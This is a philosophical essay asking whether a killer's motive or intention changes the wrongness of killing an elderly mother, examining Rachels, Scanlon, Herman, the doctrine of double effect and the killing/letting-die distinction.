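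Moreland replies that Jack and Jill did not do the same thing. He thinks that a moral act is a whole that includes a motive, an intention and a means, and that only the means was the same. Jack was loving his grandmother by being with her, while Jill was securing a place in her will. To show that intentions matter, Moreland imagines a man who punches somebody because a mad scientist has put a device in his brain, and another who throws the same punch out of hatred. Only the second punch is immoral. But the man with the device isn't acting at all, so the example shows only that a wrong act requires some intention. It doesn't show that two acts with different intentions must differ in rightness.

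In their class notes *Are intentions relevant to the moral assessment of actions?*, Green and Vargas make the case against Rachels more carefully. A man at his desk is wearing out a keyboard, digesting lunch and typing, but only "typing" describes what he is doing, because typing is what he intends. In the same way, the most accurate description of a visit depends on the visitor's intention. Green and Vargas conclude that Sullivan is right on this point but is still losing the larger argument, because Rachels could admit that intentions matter and deny that an intention to kill is always bad. A doctor who kills a patient to end extreme misery intends the death, but that intention is not obviously evil.

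Even if Jack and Jill did different things, it doesn't follow that Jill did anything wrong. If she did, she presumably ought to have done something else, and it's hard to say what. Staying away would hardly have been better for her grandmother. We could say that Jill ought to have visited out of love, but Ross would answer that she couldn't have chosen her motive. Jill wants the same thing as Daniel in Gain, an old woman's money. If wanting it doesn't make her visit wrong, something else must make his killing wrong.

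Rachels himself did not always separate motives from acts. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, a chapter of *The End of Life* (1986), he compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who, for the same reason, watches his young cousin drown. He argued that neither man behaved better, partly because both acted for personal gain and we would infer that both are bad men. But if motives bear only on character, their shared greed shows at most that the men are equally bad, not that their conduct was equally wrong.

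### Judging acts by their motives

Some people think that a motive can make an otherwise right act wrong. In one of Sverdlik's examples, Jane tells the police where a fugitive is hiding because she wants revenge, and Anita does so out of public spirit. Informing for revenge strikes some people as wrong, even though the police get the same information from both women. A long tradition of moral theory supports their view.

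David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that when we praise an action, we are praising the motive behind it and treating the action as a sign of that motive. He noticed a problem very like Ross's regress. If repaying a loan gets its merit from its motive, that motive can't be regard for the merit of repaying, because the explanation would be circular. Ross concluded that an act can be a duty whatever its motive, while Hume concluded that some other motive must give the act its merit, and he had trouble finding one for honesty about money.

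The Victorian philosopher James Martineau turned the idea into a rule. He ranked motives on a single scale, with reverence at the top, compassion just below it, fear in the middle, love of gain lower and vindictiveness at the bottom. An act is right if the person follows a higher motive over a lower one, and wrong if he does the reverse. By this ranking, Daniel acts from a high motive in Mercy, a middling one in Need and a low one in Gain.

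Martineau's rule has strange results for a case like Daniel's. Suppose he hates Ruth and would enjoy seeing her suffer for another five years, but wants her money even more. When he kills her, he follows love of gain over vindictiveness, so by the rule he acts rightly. Martineau could reply that any normal son would also feel some compassion, which would make the killing wrong. But the rule would still not condemn a son too callous to feel any.

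More generally, Sidgwick did not believe that we could settle any serious question of conduct by comparing the motives on each side. A low motive such as malevolence sometimes serves justice, as when it leads someone to pursue a real criminal. To decide whether someone should act on it in a given case, we have to compare the effects of the acts to which the competing motives lead, judging them by whatever we take to be the ultimate ends of conduct. After that comparison, we no longer need to rank the motives. Mercy killing supports Sidgwick's point, because people who agree that compassion is a noble motive still disagree about whether a son may poison his mother out of compassion.

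Michael Slote's *Morals from Motives* (2001), the best-known recent theory of this kind, drops the ranking and takes a caring motive as the standard. On his view, a prosecutor who charges a guilty man purely from malice acts wrongly. In answer to Ross, Slote argues that a malicious person may be unable to stop feeling malice but can stop himself from acting on it, so the theory does not demand the impossible.

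Rosalind Hursthouse, another virtue ethicist, argues instead in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) that an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Whether an act is right therefore depends on an ideal person's motives, not those of the person acting. A selfish man who does what a generous man would do in his place has done the right thing, although he has not acted well in the full sense, which requires the right reasons and feelings. A virtuous son would certainly not kill Ruth for her estate. Whether he might kill her to end her pain depends on how his kindness and his sense of justice fit together, and Daniel's pity alone doesn't settle that.

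Another argument is that rightness must depend on attitudes because nothing else would explain why we judge acts morally at all. Garcia, in *The Right and the Good* (an article, not Ross's book of the same name), notes that earthquakes kill people but are never morally wrong. Garcia's explanation is that earthquakes express no attitude to anybody's welfare, whereas human acts do. If acts can be wrong only because they express attitudes, it would be strange if the particular attitude made no difference. On this account, "the right thing for the wrong reason" is a loose way of talking. A fool who makes a wise move for foolish reasons does what wisdom would have recommended, but he doesn't act wisely. Likewise, Jill does what a good granddaughter would do, but she doesn't act rightly.

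The comparison with earthquakes proves less than Garcia thinks. Only a chess player can make an illegal move, and a gust of wind that knocks over a bishop breaks no rule. But whether a player's move is illegal doesn't depend on why he made it. Wrongness could work the same way, so that only an agent's acts can be right or wrong, but the agent's motive doesn't affect which they are. The comparison with wisdom is better, because "wise" does describe the thinking behind an act. The dispute is about whether "right" is more like "wise" or "legal", and Garcia's analogy can't settle that.

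### What an act means

Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* defends Mill's side by separating the permissibility of an act from its meaning, which is the significance the agent's reasons give it for the people involved. If a boy invites a girl to a dance, she may want to know whether he likes her or only wants to be seen with the popular crowd. The answer could change how she feels about him and whether she accepts, but the invitation is permissible either way.

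Scanlon explains how a motive can affect our judgement of the killer without deciding whether the killing is wrong. He distinguishes two uses of a moral principle. A person can use it to decide what to do, by asking whether the facts of the situation count decisively against the act. Someone can also use it to criticise how a person made a decision, by examining that person's actual reasons. Scanlon thinks that people confuse a flaw in the decision with a fault in the act. He allows that reasons can matter indirectly to whether an act is wrong, for example because they help to predict what somebody will do next.

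Teaching notes from Pomona College describe two of his examples. In one, a man phones his grandfather only so that his mother will stop nagging him. That isn't the best reason to call, but calling isn't wrong. In the other, a man rescues someone whose estate would go to his enemy, such as the enemy's rich relative, purely out of spite. He does the right thing for an awful reason.

The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman rejects what she calls the "acts-not-motives" view, on which we use motives to assess people but not what they do. Her most persuasive example is an emergency room doctor who follows the rule "treat the white patients first". On one shift, all the patients with the most severe injuries happen to be white, so he treats the same patients in the same order as a good doctor would. A black patient with worse injuries would have had to wait. Herman thinks the doctor obviously acts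 wrongly.

She also answers Ross. In her view, motives are products of reasoning, not just feelings that come over us, and because we can reason as we should, we can have an obligation to do so. Parfit argued against Kant's ban on treating people merely as means with the example of a gangster who pays for his coffee only because robbing the seller isn't worth the trouble. Herman therefore thinks that even this gangster's handing over the money is wrong.

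One way to test such verdicts is to ask whether the person should have done something else, since that is normally true of anyone who acts wrongly. The Pomona notes first take this test to favour Scanlon, because nobody thinks that the doctor should have treated different patients or that the gangster shouldn't have paid. But Herman does think that they should have done something else. The doctor, presumably, should have been treating people in order of need, which is a different action even on a night when it leads to the same patients. The notes end undecided but count the doctor as a good case for Herman.

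The doctor is a better case for her than the gangster because he holds a position of trust and has adopted a policy. Black patients who enter that emergency room are at risk from him even on a night when he treats everyone in the right order. We can condemn the policy, and his decision to keep working under it, without condemning his treatment of the man with the worst wound. If so, the example doesn't show that a bad reason makes an otherwise permissible act wrong.

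### Motives that change the results

Sverdlik offers a different reason to think that motives sometimes matter, and consequentialists can accept it. Two acts of the same kind can have different results because of their motives. A motive goes on guiding an act after it begins, whereas the argument he attributed to Mill treats the motive as over by then. A driver who wants to reach a concert on time drives differently when he is late. A killer who wants revenge may leave the victim's wallet behind, while a greedy killer would take it. People also care why others treat them as they do, and they react to what they find out.

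Sverdlik's example is close to Jack and Jill. Two teenage girls are due to visit their grandmother. One enjoys playing cards with her, and the other goes only out of duty and can't hide her boredom. He assigns units of happiness to each outcome.

| | Happiness of girl + grandmother if she visits | Happiness of girl + grandmother if she stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Girl who enjoys cards | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
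| Girl who goes from duty | −5 − 5 = −10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

A utilitarian should say that the card player acts rightly by visiting and that the dutiful girl acts wrongly, though she could send a kind letter instead. Their motives explain the difference, because one leads to a pleasant afternoon and the other to a miserable one. Rachels's Jill escapes this criticism because she hides her motive better and gives her grandmother as happy an afternoon as Jack does.

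Consequentialists who follow Moore can go further and count the motive itself as good or bad. Suppose that an act would lead to 10 units of good and that not doing it would lead to 12. The act is wrong for a person with an ordinary motive, but if the person's motive is worth 3 units in itself, the act brings the total to 13 and is right. In Mercy, pity could therefore justify the killing only if it were worth more than everything Ruth would lose by dying now, after subtracting the pain she would be spared. A theory that valued a feeling so highly would be hard to believe.

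Sverdlik finds the Moorean theories less plausible, and he thinks motives decide what is right only in rare cases, mostly personal gestures such as visits and kisses. He agrees with Mill that rescuing someone from drowning is right whatever the rescuer's motive. The killings in Gain, Need and Mercy are not gestures of that kind. Ruth drinks the same tea in all three and never learns Daniel's reasons, so she can't react to them.

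### Refused Treatment

In Refused Treatment, Ruth is alive and able to react. Suppose she has decided against the treatment and asks Daniel to phone the hospital and cancel it. He is delighted because he will inherit sooner, and he makes the call.

Mill, Ross, Hursthouse and Scanlon can all say that Daniel was right to make the call. Ruth is competent and has decided what should happen to her own body, and a loving son would have made the same call, though sadly. But Daniel's motive deprives the call of moral worth and gives it a dreadful meaning. If Ruth overhears how cheerful he sounds, she will have good reason to see him differently, and perhaps to change her will.

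If Daniel's greed makes the call wrong, as Slote's theory seems to imply, it is hard to say what he should do instead. If he doesn't ring, the hospital will give his mother a treatment she has refused. He could sensibly ask somebody else to ring, but if nobody else is available, he will act wrongly whatever he does. That can't be right, because making the call is plainly the better option, and he should take it.

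Herman could answer that Daniel has a better reason available. He knows that Ruth has refused, and he can make the call for that reason even if he is also looking forward to the money. It is reasonable to demand this of him, but it doesn't follow that the call is wrong if he fails to do it. Herman's doctor does help to explain why we would not want Daniel in charge. Daniel's working rule is to do whatever brings the estate sooner. If Ruth changed her mind, he might not pass the message on, and he might have talked her into refusing in the first place. Those would be serious wrongs, but what he did to her would make them wrong.

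### Wanting the money

Some people who think that motives and intentions settle whether an act is right still do not blame the desire for money. Garcia gives the example of someone who poisons a person to get an inheritance. The poisoner acts evilly because of his "subordinate, instrumental intention" to kill as a means of getting the money. His ultimate aim, to have the money, is not evil. A driver who runs over an injured man in his driveway because he is late for a film also has no evil aim. He just fails to care about the man as he should.

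This fits Bentham's view that the desire for money is not bad in itself. The jurist John Austin, whom Sverdlik discusses, pointed out that a man who digs or spins for money adds to the goods that everyone can use, so he serves the general good without aiming at it. Daniel's desire for the estate becomes sinister only when he is ready to kill for it.

In both Gain and Need, Daniel gets $300,000 by killing his mother. In Gain he wants to be richer, and in Need he wants to avoid destitution. Neither aim is evil in itself. If the evil lies in the means, it is present in both cases, because he uses the same means. The same is true of Mercy, where his aim is good.

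Jacob Zvi Mecklenburg, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, drew a similar conclusion from Genesis 9:5, where God demands an account for human life from the hand of man, and then from the hand of man's brother. He took the mention of a brother to cover a person who kills out of brotherly love to release someone from suffering. On this reading, someone who kills from mercy is as much a murderer as someone who kills for money.

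Need still differs from Gain because the shortage is real, so the fair comparison is with a greedy Daniel who faces the same shortage but kills Ruth because he wants a boat. He harms her just as much. If the shortage could ever justify killing her, it would be odd to say that the frightened Daniel may do it and the greedy Daniel may not, since Ruth's situation is the same. If the shortage can't justify it, both act wrongly. Either way, the shortage might affect whether the killing is permissible, but Daniel's fear of it does not.

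### Worse without being more wrong

Many people will accept all this and still feel that Gain is worse than Mercy. They may say that a motive can make a wrong act worse even though it doesn't make the act wrong. The abstract of *The relevance of intentions in morality and euthanasia* (1996), an article that rejects Rachels's view, cites the criminal law as support, saying that the law recognises at least that bad intentions can make a wrong act worse. But "worse" could mean that the act is more seriously wrong or that the person deserves more blame for it.

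Tal and Tierney (2023) make the best case for the second meaning in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*. They call a wrong act morally counterworthy if the person deserves blame for doing it. Counterworth mirrors Kant's moral worth, and not every wrong act has it, since people who act under coercion or in blameless ignorance may not deserve blame. To show that it depends on motives, Tal and Tierney describe three people who each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing that it is wrong. Cecile does it to be the centre of attention. Sebastian does it to humiliate his friend. Isabelle wants attention, but she also wants to do something wrong. Tal and Tierney think that Sebastian and Isabelle are much more blameworthy than Cecile.

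Someone might object that we are only blaming Sebastian and Isabelle for having worse characters. Tal and Tierney reply that the judgement stays the same if we stipulate that all three had the same character and moral record until that moment. This seems right, because a motive need not last the way a character trait does, as Adams noted in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976). Tal and Tierney admit that the objection is hard to rule out completely. Still, it is natural to blame Sebastian for what he did that night, and not only for being the sort of man who would do it.

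They draw on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that a person who acts from ill will is more blameworthy than one who only lacks good will. Someone with ill will acts for sinister reasons, such as the wish to hurt, while someone who lacks good will acts for a reason that is neutral in itself, such as the wish to be popular, and ignores the moral reasons against acting. By this standard, the greedy Daniel of Gain is like Cecile, because money is a neutral thing to want. A son who poisoned his mother because he hated her would be more blameworthy.

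Arpaly's idea can also explain why the Daniel of Need deserves less blame than the Daniel of Gain, although both want something neutral. A man who kills his mother only because the alternative is destitution gives her life more weight than one who kills her for a boat. Roughly, the smaller the temptation he gives in to, the less he cared about her. In Mercy, Daniel may have cared about her a great deal and been wrong about what that allowed him to do.

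It is harder to show that motives make the killing more seriously wrong. On McMahan's measure, one killing is more wrong than another if it would take more to justify it, and motives don't seem to affect that. Suppose that killing Ruth would be permissible if it saved enough other people's lives. It's hard to see why the number needed should be higher for a greedy son than for a pitying one.

A defender of the stronger view could say that this measure leaves out the insult. If Ruth knew what was happening, she might also complain that her son was killing her for a boat, as if she were worth less than the boat. But Scanlon can count the insult as part of the act's meaning, which would give her reason to blame Daniel more. Her complaint about losing her life would be just as strong if he wept as he poured the tea.

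## Does it matter whether the death is intended or only foreseen?

Daniel acts from greed in Gain, fear in Need and pity in Mercy, but in all three cases he intends to kill his mother. A philosopher can agree with Mill that motives don't decide whether an act is right and still think it matters a great deal whether the killer intends the death. The doctrine of double effect is the best-known version of this view. It distinguishes Mercy from Pain Relief, where Ruth's earlier death is only a side effect of treating her pain.

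### From self-defence to the four conditions

The doctrine goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that private people may never intend to kill and so had to explain how someone could lawfully kill an attacker. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". He must use no more force than he needs.

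Aquinas allowed soldiers and officers of the law to intend a death for the public good, but he added that they sin if they act from private animosity, even when the killing would otherwise be lawful. Daniel holds no public office, so Aquinas would hardly need to consider his motive.

Scholars disagree about whether this passage really states the doctrine, as Černý notes. The explicit list of conditions came much later, and Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, reports that the nineteenth-century Jesuit Joannes Gury gave the standard version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a formulation by Joseph Mangan from 1949. In plain words, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if:

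1. the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Many defenders add that the person must look for less harmful alternatives.

Roughley argues that the list reduces to two requirements, not to intend the death and to have a good enough reason for causing it. Tilting a cup is always an indifferent act, so the first condition makes sense only if "the act itself" means the act as the person intends it. The third condition gives an odd result if it is about causes rather than plans. Suppose a pilot bombs an arms depot, foreseeing that children in a nearby school will die, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The third condition would then make the raid impermissible because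 it ended the war in a way the pilot never planned, although the same raid would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. So the condition must be about the pilot's plan, and then it repeats the second.

Daniel fails the first of these in Gain, Need and Mercy. Ruth's death is his means of getting the estate, of making the money last, or of ending her pain. He doesn't want her dead for its own sake in any of these cases, and in Mercy he may be heartbroken. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) gives the example of a spy who kills his girlfriend, with deep regret, because she has found out who he is. His regret doesn't change the fact that he chose to kill her.

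The traditional Catholic ban on intending an innocent person's death has no exceptions, so no amount of money, hunger or pain could justify the three killings. A weaker, secular version says only that a reason that justifies causing a death as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means. This version leaves open whether a very great good could justify Need or Mercy.

### Pain Relief, condition by condition

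Giving someone a painkiller is good, or at least morally neutral. Daniel meets the second condition if easing the pain is all he aims at, and the third because the drug would ease the pain just as well if Ruth lived. In Mercy, by contrast, the pain stops because he has killed her.

The fourth condition is harder, because Ruth isn't dying. Philosophers usually discuss patients with days or weeks left, while she has about five years. Severe pain might well justify a drug that would shorten her life by a month, but even defenders of the doctrine would hesitate if it would shorten her life by four years. In *A philosophical case against euthanasia*, the legal philosopher John Finnis thinks it would normally be grossly unfair to cause the death of a patient who is not dying and whose pain is likely to abate, even as a side effect of treatment. According to the Stanford entry, nobody could justify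 treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that they only foresaw the death.

Moschella takes the fourth condition to require that accepting the harm not break some other moral rule, usually fairness, which she tests by imagining the roles reversed. She rejects weighing the relief against the lost time because she thinks basic human goods have no common scale. But in Pain Relief both the pain and the lost time are Ruth's, so Daniel can hardly decide what is fair without asking her. She may prefer to be in pain and see more of her grandchildren. If so, he wrongs her by giving her the drug, even if his intention is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's consent doesn't fit naturally under proportionality, and that the doctrine no longer applies if the patient would welcome an earlier death, since the doctrine is about harms and the death would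 be a benefit.

Cases like Pain Relief are also rarer than the philosophical literature suggests. According to the same entry, palliative care specialists agree that opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them properly, and it is a myth that they can be expected to hasten death. A son who believes the myth may leave his mother in pain needlessly.

### When the person giving the drug hopes to inherit

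Now suppose Daniel gives Ruth the same drug in the same dose to ease her pain, but also looks forward to the money. Does he now intend her death?

Finnis would say that Daniel doesn't intend her death, because it is not part of the plan he has chosen. A person can welcome a side effect as a "bonus" without intending it, provided he doesn't adjust his plan to make it more likely. Daniel would intend her death if his hope for it changed what he did, for example if he gave a larger dose than the pain requires.

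Another way to find out whether he intends her death is to ask whether he would still give the drug if it did not shorten her life. This works in simple cases, but it can make an intended death look merely foreseen, or a merely foreseen death look intended.

| Daniel's plan | Would he give the drug if it did not shorten her life? | Does he intend her death? |
|---|---|---|
| He gives it for the pain and is glad about the money | Yes | No |
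| He gives it only to get the estate sooner | No | Yes |
| He gives it for the pain and also to get the estate sooner, and either reason would be enough | Yes | Yes |
| He gives it for the pain, but would not if she were going to outlive the money | No | No |

In the third case, Daniel would act the same way without the prospect of Ruth's death, but he has still made her death part of his plan. In the fourth, suppose the drug costs $90,000 a year, which brings Ruth's bills, including her care, to $150,000 a year. Her $300,000 will then last two years. If she were going to live for five, Daniel would not buy the drug, because she would spend the last three without care. But the drug will also shorten her life to two years, so he buys it. He gives it to her *because* she will die sooner, but not *in order that* she will. Frances Kamm has questioned the inference the test relies on here, that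 someone who does something only because it will have a certain effect intends that effect.

Roughley has a more general doubt about such tests. A woman who drinks gin to get drunk may know that she is risking a hangover. She would avoid the hangover if she could, but that only shows what she would choose in other circumstances. In her actual circumstances, she has accepted the drunkenness and the hangover as a package. Daniel has likewise accepted Ruth's earlier death, and saying that he "merely foresees" it makes him sound like a bystander.

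A more useful question is what Daniel would do if the drug eased Ruth's pain but she showed no sign of dying. If he only hoped for the money, he would be disappointed and carry on. If he were planning her death, he would look for another way to bring it about. So under the doctrine, his greed matters only if it shapes his plan.

### Anscombe and Finnis on murder

In 1956 Elizabeth Anscombe protested against Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because he had authorised the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which she regarded as mass murder. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik 2024) reconstructs her theory of murder from her published work and unpublished papers. Anscombe denied that "murder" means wrongful killing, because if it did, nobody could argue that an act is wrong *because* it is murder. In her view, a murderer is someone who has caused a death,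 has to answer for it, and has no answer that clears him.

"I didn't know it was poison" can clear someone of murder, and sometimes "I was aiming at something else, which was legitimate" can too. But Anscombe doesn't include the advantages of killing an innocent person among such answers. If a man kills Betty to save five others, he may have a justification, but Anscombe would call it a justification for murder. By this standard, "we were running out of money" and "she was in pain" don't clear Daniel of murder any more than "I wanted a boat" does.

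She thought the intentional killing of the innocent was the "hard core" of murder because our clearest picture of a murderer is someone who is ready to kill people who have done him no wrong. In the old legal phrase "malice aforethought", "malice" meant a bad aim rather than spite, so a loving son can have it.

Anscombe also counted some unintended killings as murder, such as when a man burns down a house for the insurance money without caring whether anyone is inside, and somebody dies. The death is not part of his plan, but his disregard for life is as bad as that of many people who kill on purpose. Other unintended killings are clearly not murder. For example, a man driving a bomb out of a town swerves to throw off a policeman who is clinging to the car and blocking his view, and the policeman dies in the traffic. Anscombe claimed only that the ban on murder doesn't cover every unintended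 death.

Her argument depends on our concept of murder, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that the concept deserves such authority. Finnis gives reasons that don't depend on it. Almost every choice harms somebody's interests, so nobody could follow a rule against ever causing harm. But people can always refrain from *aiming* at harm, so a rule against that can be absolute. He also thinks that someone who chooses a death becomes the sort of person who kills for a purpose, and stays that way until he makes a contrary choice. And he holds that life is a basic good that we can't measure against others, so there can never be a better reason for destroying a life than for respecting it.

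The absolute ban depends on the last claim. Many people compare lives with other goods, for example when they think five lives are worth more than one. If they are right, an absolute ban needs a different defence. One objection to the argument about character is that it concerns what the killing does to Daniel, not what it does to Ruth. The American philosopher Warren Quinn offered a reason that does concern the victim, arguing that people have a stronger right against intended harm than against harm that is only foreseen.

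### Two bombers

McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) describes two cases that differ only in intention. In each, a pilot fighting on the just side of a war bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children to die so that the enemy will be frightened into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to kill them. In both cases, the raid kills the same children and wins the war. Most people think that only the terror bomber acts impermissibly, and the doctrine of double effect explains why.

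*Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk 2025) describes how Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen changed the pilots' motives. His altruistic terror bomber would profit from the raid but kills civilians only to end the war and limit total civilian deaths. His selfish tactical bomber attacks an ammunition factory and doesn't care about the civilians. Under the doctrine of double effect, the altruist acts wrongly, but the selfish pilot's raid can be permissible if it is proportionate and he takes proper precautions. Likewise, the pitying Daniel of Mercy acts wrongly, while a greedy Daniel may be permitted to give his mother a proper dose of painkiller.

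### Looking inward

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. If the doctrine of double effect is true, we should tell him that it depends on what he would be intending. Thomson called this "a queer performance", because the pilot should be looking at the target and the hospital rather than at his own mind. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon imagines a commander putting the same question to a prime minister and finds that answer just as odd.

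He also discusses Thomson's example of a doctor who dislikes her patient. The patient is dying in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. The doctor gives it to him and relishes the thought of his death. Her motive is bad, but it would be absurd to make the patient wait until a kinder doctor came on duty. Similarly, if Ruth's pain and her wishes are good enough reasons for giving her the drug, it is hard to see why she should go without it because Daniel would be the one giving it.

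Finnis could partly agree. If the doctor chose the drug and the dose for the pain, her pleasure at the death is incidental, and the doctrine doesn't forbid what she does. The disagreement is about a doctor who gives the same dose to get rid of the patient.

In defense of the doctrine, McMahan replies that nobody thinks we should decide what to do by inspecting our intentions, which are usually unsettled until we have decided. The terror bomber is different because he already has a plan, so his question is whether he may drop the bombs to frighten the enemy. He can answer this without inspecting his intentions, because frightening the enemy does not justify killing children.

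Scanlon also objects that permissibility applies only to the options a person can choose between, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason. This is close to Ross's point that we can't choose our motives. McMahan answers with the example of a man who could save a stranger's life by making a trivial sacrifice, but doesn't care about her and would gain nothing by it. The only reason to save her is her need, and he doesn't see it as a reason. If Scanlon were right, this man couldn't choose to save her, so it wouldn't be wrong of him to let her die. McMahan finds this unacceptable. He adds that the doctrine doesn't require people to act for the best reason, only to avoid wrongful ones. For example, it isn't wrong to refrain from theft only because you fear prison.

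McMahan still has to deal with the waiting patient. Thomson describes a husband, Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obvious that he may give it to her. McMahan thinks he may not give it to her *with the intention of killing her*, but that the rest of us should hope he does, and should even encourage him if the medicine is so costly that he has no duty to give it up. On this view, we are each responsible mainly for our own intentions, and preventing other people's bad intentions matters much less than saving lives.

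This answers the worry that the doctrine would make the patient wait, but it has the uncomfortable result that the spiteful doctor who intends the death acts impermissibly even though everyone else has good reason to want her to go ahead. *Intention and permissibility* (Saemi 2009) discusses a distinction from Matthew Hanser that makes this less paradoxical. "May one give this drug?" is a question about a kind of act, and intention is irrelevant to it. "Did she act permissibly in giving it?" is about one person's particular act, and here intention might matter. But Saemi sees a drawback. If a bad intention is enough to make a particular act impermissible, then someone who believes in voodoo acts impermissibly by sticking pins in a doll.

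Another repair is to count an act as permissible if somebody *could* do it with a good intention, so that nobody has to examine their own intentions. Frugé (2018) argues that this fails because there is no reason to give possible good intentions more weight than possible bad ones.

### The problem of closeness

If so much depends on what Daniel aims at, he can try to describe his aim more narrowly. In Gain he might say he only needed a death certificate, and in Mercy that he only wanted Ruth to fall asleep and never wake up in pain. As Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem*, intentions are so fine-grained that it seems an agent hardly ever needs to intend the harm itself.

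Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces this problem to a 1967 article by Philippa Foot. Anscombe later discussed a case that illustrates it. A caver is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the people behind him can get out only by blowing him up with dynamite. They could say that they want to clear the exit and would not mind if he survived. If this shows that they don't intend his death, the doctrine forbids almost nothing.

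The obvious reply, that some harms are too close to what a person intends to count as side effects, needs a measure of closeness, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. If a harm counts as intended whenever it is certain to follow from the means, the tactical bomber intends the children's deaths. Requiring a conceptual link doesn't work either because, as Roughley points out, it isn't plausible that crushing a skull *entails* killing.

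Quinn asked whether the person deliberately involves the victim in something to achieve his purpose, and whether she comes to harm as a result, instead of asking whether he intends the harm. The people in the cave use the stuck man in this way, and the terror bomber uses the children in the same way. Quinn thought such acts needed a stronger justification, not that they were always wrong. Daniel's act in Gain meets the test, since he gets Ruth to drink the tea to further his own plan, whatever he says about certificates. But his act in Pain Relief seems to meet it as well, since he gets Ruth to take the drug to ease her pain, and taking it harms her. The Stanford entry makes the same point about risky surgery. If Quinn's test puts Pain Relief and Mercy in the same class, it no longer explains the contrast that made the doctrine attractive.

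*Plans and their Accomplishment* takes a simpler approach. It gives the example of someone who plans to kill the first mammal he sees at the zoo, which happens to be a human being. He could say that he intended to kill a mammal and not a human, but we all recognise this as sophistry. The paper argues that such cases are therefore not real counterexamples to the doctrine. This is convincing for the zoo case, because the mammal he aims at is a human being, but less convincing for Mercy, because sleeping without pain is not the same as being dead.

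Moschella accepts the narrow view of intention. She thinks that someone who pushes a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people intends only that his body stop the trolley, not that he die. She thinks the push is still wrong because it is unfair to force this on him, and she would presumably say the same about a son who drugs his mother without asking her. Her view also supports a second objection to the narrow description of Mercy. She counts health, as well as life, among the goods that nobody may intentionally damage. Making Ruth permanently unconscious surely damages her health, so Daniel would be aiming at a forbidden harm even if he didn't aim at her death.

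This second objection may prove too much. When nothing else controls a dying patient's pain, doctors sometimes sedate the patient until death without providing food or water. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock argued in 1997 that the doctrine would forbid this practice if applied consistently, although law and medicine usually accept it. A defender who closes the loophole for Daniel by forbidding anyone to aim at permanent unconsciousness would seem to condemn these doctors too. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys versions of the closeness objection and argues that the strongest may be a dilemma and remains unsolved.

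## Is letting an elderly relative die for money any better than killing them?

In Withheld Help, Daniel finds his mother choking and does nothing, because he wants her estate. He intends her death just as he does in Gain, where he poisons her, so the doctrine of double effect gives no reason to judge the two cases differently. But if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, as the doctrine of doing and allowing holds, letting her die may be less wrong than poisoning her, even though Daniel is just as greedy and Ruth loses the same five years.

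### Smith and Jones

Rachels attacked the doctrine in his 1975 article on euthanasia, to which Sullivan replied. In it he first compared Smith and Jones, the two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. Smith sneaks into the bathroom while his six-year-old cousin is in the bath, drowns him and makes it look like an accident. Jones sneaks in with the same plan, but before he can act the boy falls, knocks himself out and lies with his face under the water. Jones is pleased and waits beside the bath, ready to finish the drowning himself, but the boy drowns without his help.

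Rachels's inference has five steps:

1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die.
2. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith.
3. Jones did not behave less badly than Smith.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.
5. So if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, something else about them must explain it.

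In *The End of Life*, Rachels named this the Bare Difference Argument and compared it to a school experiment with two similar candles, one under a bell jar and one outside. Only the candle in the jar goes out, which shows that burning depends on air. Rachels compared Smith and Jones in the same way, and thought that our judgement did not change when we replaced killing with letting die. To support step 3, he imagined Jones pleading that he had only stood there and watched, which Rachels called a "grotesque perversion of moral reasoning". Daniel could make the same plea in Withheld Help, and it is hard to imagine anybody accepting it.

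Step 5 introduces motive. Rachels pointed out that we read about murders for personal gain almost every day, whereas most of the cases of letting die that we hear about involve doctors acting out of humanity. He argued that we therefore learn to think killing is much worse than letting die, when we are reacting to the murderer's greed and the doctor's compassion. In 1986 he added that murderers usually kill healthy people, while the doctors' patients are dying. If he is right, people who are more shocked by Gain than by Withheld Help have misunderstood their own reaction.

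But Withheld Help differs from Jones's case, because Jones went to the bathroom to commit a murder, while Daniel may have gone to the kitchen with no plan to kill. *Is Killing No Worse than Letting Die?* (Nesbitt, 1995) argues that the usual examples are poor tests because the man who lets someone die was also ready to kill, and that without this feature they support the view that killing is worse. Suppose that one Daniel has the sedative in his pocket when he finds Ruth choking, and that another would take advantage of an accident but would never poison anybody. Most mothers would prefer the second as a son.

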